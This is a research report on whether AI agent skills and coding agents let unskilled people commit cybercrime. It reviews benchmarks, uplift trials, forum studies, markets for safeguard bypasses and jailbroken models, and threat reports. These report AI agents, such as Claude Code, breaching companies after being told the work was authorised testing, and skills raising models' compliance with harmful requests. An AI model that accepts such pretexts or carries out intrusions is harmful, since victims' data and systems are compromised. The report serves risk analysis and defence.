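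An agent can take an unsafe action without completing a crime. Across all three environments, skills raised the share of harmful requests that agents completed from 25.3% to 31.4%. In the environment with fraud and cybercrime, which is the most relevant here, the share rose only from 10.3% to 12.7%, or about 12 more completed tasks out of 505 attempts. Unsafe actions increased most in the simulated household, where one agent had refused to put a phone in a microwave until it had a skill.

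The results also don't separate willingness from competence. An agent that was already willing to carry out a harmful request, but couldn't work the controls, would look more dangerous once a skill taught it how. The microwave example suggests that willingness changed in at least some cases. In a closer look at one model, Qwen3-30B took an unsafe action with skills on 50 of the 151 harmful requests it had handled safely without them. Of the 165 requests it had handled unsafely without skills, it handled only 11 safely with them.

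The team also tested a checker that reviewed each action before the agent could take it. The checker cut unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points, depending on the environment, but also lowered success on harmless tasks by about 6 points. It has to run alongside the agent, so it protects against misuse only if someone other than the offender controls the agent.

If these results hold for larger models, counting the harmful skills on the registries understates how many skills can help with harmful tasks, because some ordinary skills help too. Removing every harmful skill would then leave some of that help available.

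### How much skills help with ordinary work

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of how skills affect competence. It covers 87 tasks in eight fields, from office work to natural science, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each task came with skills that people had written or chosen for that kind of work, and the skills were not allowed to contain the answer. The team ran each task with and without the skills, three times each, on 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, and used automatic tests to check the results.

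Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. But skills worsened results on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because they prescribed one elaborate method when the model had a simpler one that worked. Long, exhaustive skills raised the pass rate by only 0.7 points.

The average gain is probably higher than a typical skill would deliver, because the organisers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and supplied the right skills with each task. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, argue that hand-picked skills show the most that skills can contribute, because a person has already done the hardest part, working out which knowledge is relevant.

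Agents do worse when they have to find their own skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on 84 *SkillsBench* tasks with a collection of 34,000 skills, and found that performance fell substantially as agents had to do more of the choosing, even while the right skills were still available. *SkillNet* (2026) also reports a clear drop when agents had to use a large library, and a bigger one on hard tasks. A novice searching a registry for hacking skills is in a similar position, and may be no better than the agent at recognising a good one.

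### Can a model write the skill itself?

If models could write good skills for themselves, public skills would matter much less, since anyone with an agent could ask for one. Li and colleagues tested this with three of the combinations. The agent first wrote its own skills and then did the task with only those. Its pass rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, whereas human-written skills raised it by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them used up effort that should have gone into the task, and sometimes the skill was wrong but written confidently.

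*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no reliable benefit from model-written skills on data-science tasks, for small, large or reasoning models. The test used models that were already old, such as GPT-4o.

The result is different when a stronger model writes skills for a weaker one. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote skills for Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose success rate on 30 tasks rose from 23% to 40%. With deliberately faulty skills, the rate was 20%. Thirty tasks is a small sample, so the drop from 23% to 20% means little, but the gain from the good skills is large enough to take seriously.

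Skills therefore seem to help when they contain information that the model running them lacks. That information can come from a human expert or a better model, but a model can't supply it just by writing down what it already has. This suggests that a skill written by an experienced criminal could help with misuse, while many of the skills that hobbyists generate with an agent in a few minutes probably help very little.

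### Security tasks

*SkillsBench* includes seven cybersecurity tasks. Skills raised the average pass rate on them from 29.5% to 48.4%, a gain of 18.9 points, the third largest among the benchmark's eight fields. But seven tasks is a very small sample, and some are defensive, such as detecting intrusions.

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs of an agent on 15 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with professional security tools. It had either almost no written guidance or one of three sets of expert notes and procedures, the largest more than 4,000 lines long.

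The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts (77.8%) with almost no guidance and 39 of 45 (86.7%) with the most guidance. This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 6.8 percentage points to a gain of 24.6, so the data are compatible with no benefit and with one as large as that in *SkillsBench*.

Chacko and colleagues suggest that the agent didn't need much guidance because its tools gave immediate, structured feedback on whether each step had worked. If so, skills would help more in attacks where feedback is slow or vague, which might include a fraud that depends on a victim replying to an e-mail next week. They acknowledge that the puzzles may instead have been too easy, since an agent that already solves 78% of them has little room to improve. The experiment also predates the skill format, so the agent received all the guidance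 at the start instead of opening a file when it needed one.

Both explanations imply that the agent could already do most of the work by itself, so a novice using it without the skill would have had most of what the expert notes offered, at least on this kind of puzzle.

### Novices with and without AI

Results for agents working alone don't show what an untrained person can do with an agent. The best trial so far is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation RAND carried out for the British government's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. Half had access to leading AI models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

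Access to AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks with or without it, and most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group, but these differences weren't significant either.

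AI helped the novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Refusals slowed participants down but did not necessarily stop them. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-ups.

The trial was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, with two models from early 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge in them, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

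The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible, but they ran the agent themselves and did not test novices. They had also set the puzzles, so they knew what a solved challenge looked like, and the targets were passive systems that nobody was defending. Even so, the change in a few months was very large, and it came from better models and from agents that act instead of chatbots that advise, without any expert instructions.

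In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder and more realistic task. They recruited 40 people, paired them by penetration-testing experience, and gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in a test network. Most of the network was internal, so testers had to break into one machine before reaching the next.

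| Result | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Found weaknesses on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked something out of bounds | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The agent working alone scored higher than the average person using it, and nearly three times as high as the average person without it. Someone with no expertise could presumably have got the agent's score by starting it and leaving it to run. But the agent alone never got into the internal network, whereas 13 of the 20 people who worked with it did. Those 20 people intervened 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, most often to tell the agent what to do next. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

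So in late 2026 the agent could supply most of the competence needed at the edge of a network, but a person still contributed something further in, which is the part of an attack that the Conti ransomware group's manual covers. It is unclear how much of that contribution requires training, because the participants had experience of such work. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a newcomer working with an AI agent for almost a year, but she was the only student in the study and also one of the researchers.

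None of these trials compared the same agent with and without a hacking skill. They show that AI agents help people achieve more in an attack, but not how much a skill adds.

### Do skills help weaker models most?

A common prediction is that skills help weaker models most, since these have the most to learn. A related one is that stronger models will make skills unnecessary. The table divides Li and colleagues' 18 combinations of model and agent into three groups of six by pass rate without skills. The averages are calculated from their results.

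| Group | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Pass rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest six | 45% | 58% | 13 | 1.3 |
| Middle six | 33% | 52% | 19 | 1.6 |
| Weakest six | 24% | 41% | 17 | 1.7 |

Weaker models gained proportionally more, which agrees with the studies that *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reviews. That survey treats the pattern as a hypothesis because the studies used different set-ups and definitions of gain. But the middle group gained the most in percentage points. The weakest combination, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, rose only from 16% to 20%.

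Some weak models may gain little because they don't follow a skill's instructions closely. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) scored how closely models followed the instructions in 500 real skills. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100, and several cheaper models scored between 57 and 60. The researchers work at Tessl, whose business is skills, but this finding doesn't obviously favour the company. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, scored 85 and also had the largest gain in *SkillsBench*, 25.7 points. Someone can therefore avoid an AI company's account bans without settling for a model that handles skills badly.

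A better model usually helps more than a skill does. GPT-5.5 without any skills passed 51.5% of the *SkillsBench* tasks in one agent program, a higher rate than eight of the 18 combinations achieved with skills. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found that the choice of model affected success more than changing a skill's text did. But MiniMax M2.7, a small model, did slightly better with skills than some stronger models did without them.

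The second prediction has not come true for ordinary work. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rates in the benchmark and still gained 16 points from skills in one agent program and 20 in another. The average gain has not shrunk since an earlier version of *SkillsBench*, which found a gain of 16.2 points across seven combinations, although the tasks have also changed. Claude Opus 4.8 gained less than its predecessor in the same agent program (8.4 points against 11.1), but one pair of models is not enough to show a trend. *SkillBuffBench* will test newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but has no results yet.

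For the security puzzles, the prediction looks close to true. An agent with a 2025 model solved more than three-quarters of one set with hardly any guidance, and agents with early 2026 models solved all of another set with no guidance. A good skill might still help on real networks, which are harder. The agent failed to get past the edge of Yu and colleagues' network, for example.

As models become more capable, a skill's effect on willingness may therefore matter more than its effect on competence. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, skills quadrupled the share of prohibited requests that models complied with, from 8.7% to 35.0%. In *SkillsBench*, skills multiplied the average pass rate by only 1.5. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be combined, and the first overstates the help to a determined user, who can rephrase a refused request until it works. The effect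 on willingness also depends on the model. A harmful skill barely increased GPT-5.4 Mini's compliance, and a skill has no refusals to overcome in a model whose safeguards have already been removed.

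## Has the removal of AI safeguards become a product?

Since 2023, sellers have offered customers ways around AI models' refusals. Some advertised chatbots that would supposedly answer anything. Others sell access to ordinary commercial models through stolen or fake accounts. Much of what sellers called custom criminal AI was someone else's model under a new name. Altered copies of open-weight models are probably the more serious problem, and people may not have to pay for them.

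### "Unrestricted" chatbots

WormGPT, the best known of these chatbots, appeared in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Sellers typically claimed to have removed a language model's safeguards, and often to have trained it further on hacking material. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions on cybercrime forums in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* and found developers advertising new products of this kind on most of the major forums until late 2024. One advertisement from early 2023, which they reproduce without the product's name, promised an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with anything illegal, with unlimited text and complete anonymity.

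One heavily publicised product left the market after a short time. People who said they were its developers then played it down, calling it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and complaining about the press coverage. They wrote that anyone could get the same results because the product ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021 that predates ChatGPT and whose makers never trained it to refuse requests. If their statement is true, there were no safeguards to remove, and customers paid for a convenient way to use a free, outdated model.

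The developers had a motive to make their product sound harmless, since the coverage could also attract the police. But their account fits what Hughes and colleagues found among users. Most posts about these products were requests for free access or speculation about the future of hacking, and many reviewers did not find the products particularly useful. Many of these products also seem to be the same few systems under different names. Lin and colleagues examined 212 such services in 2023 and traced them to eight underlying systems, according to Hughes and colleagues' summary of the study.

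Criminals also discussed WormGPT less than its fame suggests. It was the subject of fewer than 25 threads at a time, while the researchers' keyword search for AI topics found about 2,600 threads in an average month. Interest in the whole category declined after early 2024. Forum members mostly turned to "jailbreaking", which means getting mainstream models to answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse.

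### New names for commercial models

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the criminal market for AI tools matured that year. Sellers offered free versions with advertisements and charged more for extra features such as image generation. They promised that almost every notable tool would help with phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people's passwords or money.

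Google's account and the forum study can both be right, because Google described what sellers advertised, while Hughes and colleagues looked at what users said about the products. Well-advertised products can still have few satisfied customers. For *AI in the underground*, Sophos also collected advertisements for AI tools on criminal forums in the spring of 2026. It did not test the sellers' claims, and it noted that they use the AI label partly as marketing. One seller had connected an already well-known attack tool to a commercial AI model.

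Google investigated one product that its sellers advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the product ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini, connected to free agent software. Customers who believed the advertisement would have thought that no AI company could see their requests or cut them off, but the companies could do both. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could link to the product. It concluded more broadly that criminals struggle to develop their own models and depend on mature commercial ones.

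### Stolen and pooled accounts

A business that resells commercial models needs a steady supply of accounts. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found sellers offering 70% to 90% off normal subscription prices. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security, but his examples are specific. In August 2026 someone posted data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It contained thousands of working logins to major technology and AI services, and dozens of working API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had not authorised, and an organisation received a bill for nearly $1 million.

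Other resellers abuse free offers. One collected the $100 credits that Amazon gives to new customers and used them to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models. An error by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. At a company offering free trials of AI video, Okta logged over 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses.

In the May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google describes government-linked Chinese groups using software that opens accounts in bulk or combines many accounts into one service, so that banning any single account has little effect on them. SecurityBrief US describes a case from a later Google report in which an attacker broke into a company's cloud system, switched on its AI services and requested more computing power to run them.

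All of this makes AI models cheaper and bans less of a nuisance, but a model will generally refuse the same requests from a thief as from a paying customer. Many buyers may also have no interest in crime beyond getting the discount. Kirk thinks it highly probable that some are people in China, who can't use the leading American models directly, and the forum members in the study by Hughes and colleagues often just wanted a way around usage limits. The number of stolen accounts is therefore a poor measure of the demand for misuse. Stolen accounts matter more to investigators, because an attack run through a stranger's account is harder to trace.

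Customers also get cheated, as they did in the older markets for stolen card numbers. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams in 2026, usually offers of access to Claude that the seller did not have. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that even a reseller who delivers something may send requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one. A novice who bought such access to help with an attack might blame the skill, or themselves, for the cheaper model's poor results.

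### Storm-2139

The clearest case of someone selling the removal of safeguards itself is a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, and in February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* mentions two more in the United States, whose names Microsoft withheld.

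Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three roles. Creators built tools to bypass the safeguards of AI services, including Microsoft's own. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often in several tiers at different prices. Users then made images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The network used hijacked customer accounts, and according to CyberScoop it produced thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but Microsoft was in a good position to know what had happened on its own service.

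The division of labour resembles ransomware-as-a-service, except that the customers had as little to do as those of a booter, a service that carries out denial-of-service attacks for hire. For this kind of harm, producing the image is all or nearly all of the offence, so a product that gets past the refusals removes most of the barrier. Hackers still have more work to do after a model complies.

Because the images came from Microsoft's computers, Microsoft could find the accounts and go after the people behind them. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* now lists the network among the operations Microsoft has disrupted.

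### Why a packaged bypass wears out

Microsoft's position was typical of companies that run hosted models, which stay on the company's own computers and which customers use over the internet. When someone finds a way past the safeguards, the company can retrain the model, add a filter or close accounts, and customers can't keep the old version. A skill that contains such a bypass should therefore lose its value quickly.

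Hughes and colleagues found that forum users' early successes in bypassing safeguards gave way to frustration after late 2024. Working methods became hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week, although many users said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had weaker safeguards than American ones. In the first half of 2026 people were still looking for bypasses, but the methods were becoming more elaborate. Google reported in May 2026 that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough in defeating the core security of the leading models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes using lessons from disrupted operations to strengthen the company's safeguards.

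Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more criminals offering to hire or work with specialists who can get useful results from AI for them. This is another sign that the know-how is hard to package, because criminals would have less reason to pay a specialist if they could download something that kept working.

Forums are a biased sample, though, because developers most easily find methods that are posted in public, and people whose methods still work have good reason to keep them private. Private bypasses may well last longer than a week. Some attackers also don't need to buy anything. In 2025, Google described a China-linked attacker who used no special product and got help from Gemini after an initial refusal. Google says it has since strengthened the model.

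The argument is also weaker for services than for files. Exploit kits lasted for years because their operators kept replacing short-lived web domains, and a seller could replace bypasses that stop working in the same way. As an invented example, suppose a bypass works for seven days. If people find a skill containing it at a steady rate over the year after publication, only about one in 50 finds it while the bypass still works. If a subscription service uses the same bypass, and its operator takes a day to find each replacement, the service works seven days out of eight. So removing safeguards from hosted models can be a product, but someone has to maintain it, and most people who publish skills do not maintain them.

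### One altered copy is enough

Open-weight models also come with safeguards, and some of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested refused nearly every prohibited request when they had no skill. But the developer can't repair an altered copy, monitor its use or ban its users. Once one person removes the safeguards and posts the altered model, anyone can download it.

A skill could let novices remove a model's safeguards themselves, but they have little need to when they can download a model that someone else has already altered. Suppose that altering a model takes a skilled person 20 hours, so that 1,000 people doing it separately would spend 20,000 hours. A skill that let an agent do most of the work might reduce that to one hour each, or 1,000 hours in total. If one person instead altered the model and shared it, the total would be 20 hours, and the other 999 would only have to download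 it.

Hughes and colleagues found that where altered models were still around, forum members said surprisingly little about using them, beyond pointing newcomers to them. The researchers also found people requesting and advertising AI "skills" in 2026. These were probably agent skills, but it isn't clear whether any were for removing safeguards.

The procedure could still be worth packaging in some cases. After a developer releases a new model, a skill could shorten the wait for an altered copy or remove the need for an expert to make one. A single altered copy may also not suit everyone. Hughes and colleagues cite a study which found that people in child abuse communities retrain open models both to get round restrictions and to adapt them to what they want. If a website takes down the altered models, instructions are also easier to repost than the models, which are very large files.

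This argument does not depend much on how many altered models are in circulation, because one good copy of each leading model is enough. Download counts would also be a poor measure of misuse, as they are for skills on ClawHub, since many people want an unrestricted model for fiction, research or curiosity.

A better objection is that most people would get little use from the finished copy. Forum members said offline models were far worse than hosted ones, slow, demanding to run and "frozen in time", because a downloaded model doesn't improve. These drawbacks leave room for sellers even when the model is free, just as criminals sold improved versions of the Zeus toolkit after its code had leaked. In 2023, for example, one forum member charged $1 for a fake nude image of any woman the customer chose, or $75 for 90 images. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the prices of such services could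 be used to measure how well safeguards work, since customers would have little reason to pay if a mainstream tool did the same thing for free. A mainstream tool did so in early 2026, when users of Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people with little need to bypass safeguards.

Model quality matters more for attacks on computers, where the forum complaints are already somewhat dated. By late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by months. GLM 5.1 was already close to Claude Opus 4.8 at following a skill's instructions. A downloaded copy does not improve, but its owner can replace it when someone removes the safeguards from a newer model.

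Stronger safeguards on hosted models therefore mostly delay low-skill actors. If open-weight models are less than a year behind the hosted ones that solved all of RAND's simulated attacks, a copy with its safeguards removed can probably do about as well already, or will soon, for someone with the computing power to run it. A skill that gets past a hosted model's refusals could give that person access to the stronger model sooner, but only until the developer noticed.

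## Are unskilled people attacking with AI agents, and are skills the reason?

Some unskilled people are attacking with AI agents. In the best-documented case, a man who gave vague instructions to an AI agent had broken into at least 14 companies by June 2026. But he doesn't seem to have used a packaged skill, and most of the attackers who used skills were capable people who had written their own. Researchers who read criminal forums up to July 2026 found few novices getting much out of AI, although forum members had begun to ask for skills.

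### One attacker's logs

The man ran his AI agents on a server he had broken into, and launched further attacks from it. The server's owner found out, copied the man's working directory and gave it to OALABS, a group of malware researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recorded sessions. The man did almost all the hacking with Anthropic's Claude Code and a little with OpenAI's Codex. The recordings contain his instructions, the agents' actions and the models' reasoning, so they show fairly clearly where the know-how came from.

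According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, Claude did most of the technical work. The attacker often gave it a target in a few words. Claude then researched the exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had got in, and collected data and passwords. After each success it wrote a report estimating the value of the stolen data. The attacker told the agents this was authorised security testing, and in more than 1,000 sessions Claude objected nine times and Codex once. Most objections came when he asked how to make money from the data, but he eventually got a list of suggestions.

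He did much worse at what the agent left to him. The logs contain no sign that he earned anything from the 14 companies. He also made himself easy to identify. He asked Claude to help with his CV, which gave his full name, location and education, and he accidentally revealed his home internet address. The researchers believe that he is a young man in Ethiopia. In the four-stage example at the start of this report, the agent would have carried him through obtaining tools, getting in and using the access. He apparently got stuck at the last stage, getting paid, as many of LockBit's affiliates did.

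The man was not a complete beginner. The Claude installation he used had belonged to a software developer, and his directory held several others he had stolen, so he probably hijacked other people's agents regularly. The logs don't show what he could have done with older tools, so we can't tell how much the agent added to his abilities.

Help Net Security mentions no packaged skill. It quotes the researchers as saying the agent supplied much of the structure and technical execution the attacker seemed to lack. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least a generation old when OALABS published its findings. OALABS, which had earlier studied the leaked Conti manual, remarks that often the only difference between an authorised test and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report. The attacker got his procedure by asking the agent, rather than from a written manual like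 the one Conti had to produce for its affiliates.

Other recovered logs suggest he is not unique. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt records that offenders left on computers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), which reported on the same research, describes hackers of all skill levels using AI to develop attacks, mostly with closed models rather than open-weight ones. But these logs come only from people careless enough to expose them, so they probably overrepresent unskilled attackers.

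### What the AI companies see

In an August threat report, Anthropic (2025) described a ransomware seller with only basic coding skills who used Claude to build the software and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or repaired essential parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. AI had apparently let an unskilled person supply ransomware, which took skilled programmers at LockBit.

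The gain over older tools is less clear. Ransomware code and builders leaked from Babuk in 2021 and LockBit in 2022, and an unskilled seller could have repackaged those instead. It is also unclear how many customers the seller had, or whether any of them attacked anyone.

A later and much larger Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched what each account holder had asked Claude to do against a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

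Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scoring method may also explain part of it, because the same person making the same requests would probably score higher after Claude became more capable. The score also doesn't measure whether attacks succeeded.

The study's most relevant finding is that an account holder's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, so their sample would have included unskilled people who made progress but few who asked some clumsy questions and gave up. Leaving out those failures makes skill look less important than it is.

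The 832 accounts also used Claude much more for preparation than for working inside a victim's network. Two-thirds (560) used it to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move between a victim's computers. When the study grouped accounts by technique, those 54 had the highest average risk score. In the second half of the year, more low- and mid-skilled people used Claude during live attacks, but Guru and colleagues do not say how many.

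Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of its headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The best support for this is a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got inside at least 14 of them. Claude helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw and build a site where anyone could look up members of the targeted political movement by name. Anthropic doesn't say what the hacktivist could do before using AI, but they may have started with some ability, since they built a custom scanner to find other people's AI keys.

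The report also describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They often gave the AI a general goal and let it work out how an unfamiliar network was organised. One of them broke into a software company and took the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But most of the affiliates' intrusions began with stolen logins, which they had collected on a huge scale. One affiliate had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that the developers had left inside. AI allowed the affiliates to expand a business they had already established.

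Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It also found that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. The attacks mostly used familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

### Did the attackers use skills?

A packaged skill is one kind of standing instruction, which is text that an agent reads each time so the user does not have to repeat it. Several of the attackers used some form of standing instruction. The table adds two cases from Google and three more from Anthropic's threat reports.

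| Case and date of report | Attacker | Standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, August 2025 | Basic coding skills | Agent skills did not exist yet |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, August 2025 | A criminal whom Anthropic called sophisticated | Own instruction file |
| Breach of 14 companies, June 2026 | Low-skilled | None mentioned |
| Russian espionage, September 2026 | Group with apparent state links | Own skills |
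| Search for unknown flaws in security products, September 2026 | Chinese-speaking group that included two computing students | Own skill for at least one step |
| Hacktivist, September 2026 | One person, prior ability unknown | Public attack framework |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, September 2026 | Experienced data thieves | Unclear |
| Research into software flaws, May 2026 (Google) | Apparently state-linked | Public skill |
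| Theft of thousands of logins, September 2026 (Google) | Financially motivated, ability unclear | Playbooks in text files, author unclear |

The Russian group shows how skills can help attackers who are already capable. It automated much of its work, from registering web addresses for deceptive e-mails to rebuilding its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic says the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the skills that ran these workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its skills let a small number of experts attack more often, rather than bringing in new attackers. More frequent attacks by experts can do more damage than a modest improvement in novices' chances of success.

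The students were not novices either. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The group wrote a skill that decrypted manufacturers' software so that their agents could search it for flaws. Anthropic's report also has an appendix of skills that threat actors developed for their own workflows.

Only one of the cases clearly involves a skill that someone else had published. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that threat actors had experimented with a public skill containing lessons from more than 85,000 real software flaws, collected between 2010 and 2016. Google thinks such a skill could lead a model to notice logic errors it would otherwise miss. This kind of skill ought to help, because it contains information that a model may not apply without prompting. But Google discusses it under the heading of state-sponsored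 attackers, and doesn't say whether the experiment led to an attack.

The theft of logins is harder to classify. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a team of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The agents stole thousands of logins in under six hours and handled errors without an operator. According to CyberInsider, they used text files as playbooks. A folder containing such a file is very nearly an agent skill. If the attacker had downloaded the playbooks, this would be the clearest case so far of a package supplying the know-how for an attack, but the attacker may well have written them, perhaps with the chatbot's help.

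Unskilled attackers may get more from public attack frameworks than from skills. A framework is software that runs several AI agents, gives each a part of the attack and passes the results between them. Guru and colleagues call this kind of software scaffolding, and they expect it to distinguish the most dangerous attackers as individual techniques become common. The highest-scoring account in their study belonged to a state-sponsored group that had built its own scaffolding in 2025. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had used at least as many techniques, but the group's agent could link its techniques together and carry out most of an attack by itself. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that public frameworks gave much of the same scaffolding to anyone who downloaded them, and that the hacktivist and a Russian-speaking criminal had both used one.

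So packaged know-how is spreading, though mostly not as skills. More of the attackers may have used skills than the reports suggest, because skills can be easy to overlook in a long investigation and reports on model misuse focus on what the model did.

### What people say on criminal forums

Hughes and colleagues, at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, which goes back more than 15 years. They used 13 search terms, such as "Claude", "LLM" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI). After discarding everything from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they had 97,895 discussion threads up to 10 December 2025.

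Two researchers read 3,203 of these threads. They chose 300 at random, spread over time and across forums, and another 300 from across the topics a computer program had identified. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. Combining these sources kept the researchers from badly misjudging the forums, because the threads the language model picked were mostly about AI coding, which was a small part of what members did with AI.

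The team also asked the language model to label threads in which someone said AI had helped them past a barrier. It labeled 106, or about 0.1%. The researchers read those threads and found that the labels were almost always wrong, so they did not use the figure. The study therefore does not measure how many novices AI helped, and its conclusions rest on the researchers' own reading of threads.

Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly saved time for people who were already skilled. Forum members used it instead of searching for error messages or copying code from websites, often for their legitimate jobs. Some were impressed, including one who had spent an hour trying ten scripts for a routine e-mail task and then got a working one from ChatGPT on the first attempt. But members who had tried AI on larger projects said that users had to know enough to spot and correct its mistakes. Experienced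 users often mocked people who posted AI-written attack tools. The researchers saw no credible accounts of anyone using a language model to find new flaws in software.

Novices had less use for AI because they already had ready-made scripts, which forum members sell, or give away once the scripts become less effective. This is the baseline problem from the first section, and it applies to skills too. Hughes and colleagues also argue that most of these people were not held back by a lack of technical skill. Much forum business consists of fraud, fake accounts and schemes for earning money from advertising, where the difficult parts are finding customers or victims and avoiding detection. Newcomers also valued the company of other hackers and did not want an AI as their teacher.

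### The forums in 2026

Claude became popular for coding on the forums from January 2026, as it did in ordinary software companies. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July, for a total of 175,290 threads. The added period averaged about 11,000 new threads a month, compared with 2,600 a month before, although changes in what the archive collects may account for some of the increase.

The main conclusion held. Members were using Claude for the ordinary programming that illegal businesses need, and many newcomers complained that they couldn't get useful results from it. People often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. They mostly used agents to automate dull administrative work and run fake accounts.

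This part of the study rests on weaker evidence. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of them (95%) picked by the language model, although they had found that threads picked this way were unrepresentative. Because the model was looking for discussions of AI coding and hacking, the sample should make successful AI use look more common than it is. The many complaints in it therefore strengthen the conclusion that novices were struggling, but the bias weakens any claim about how popular something was.

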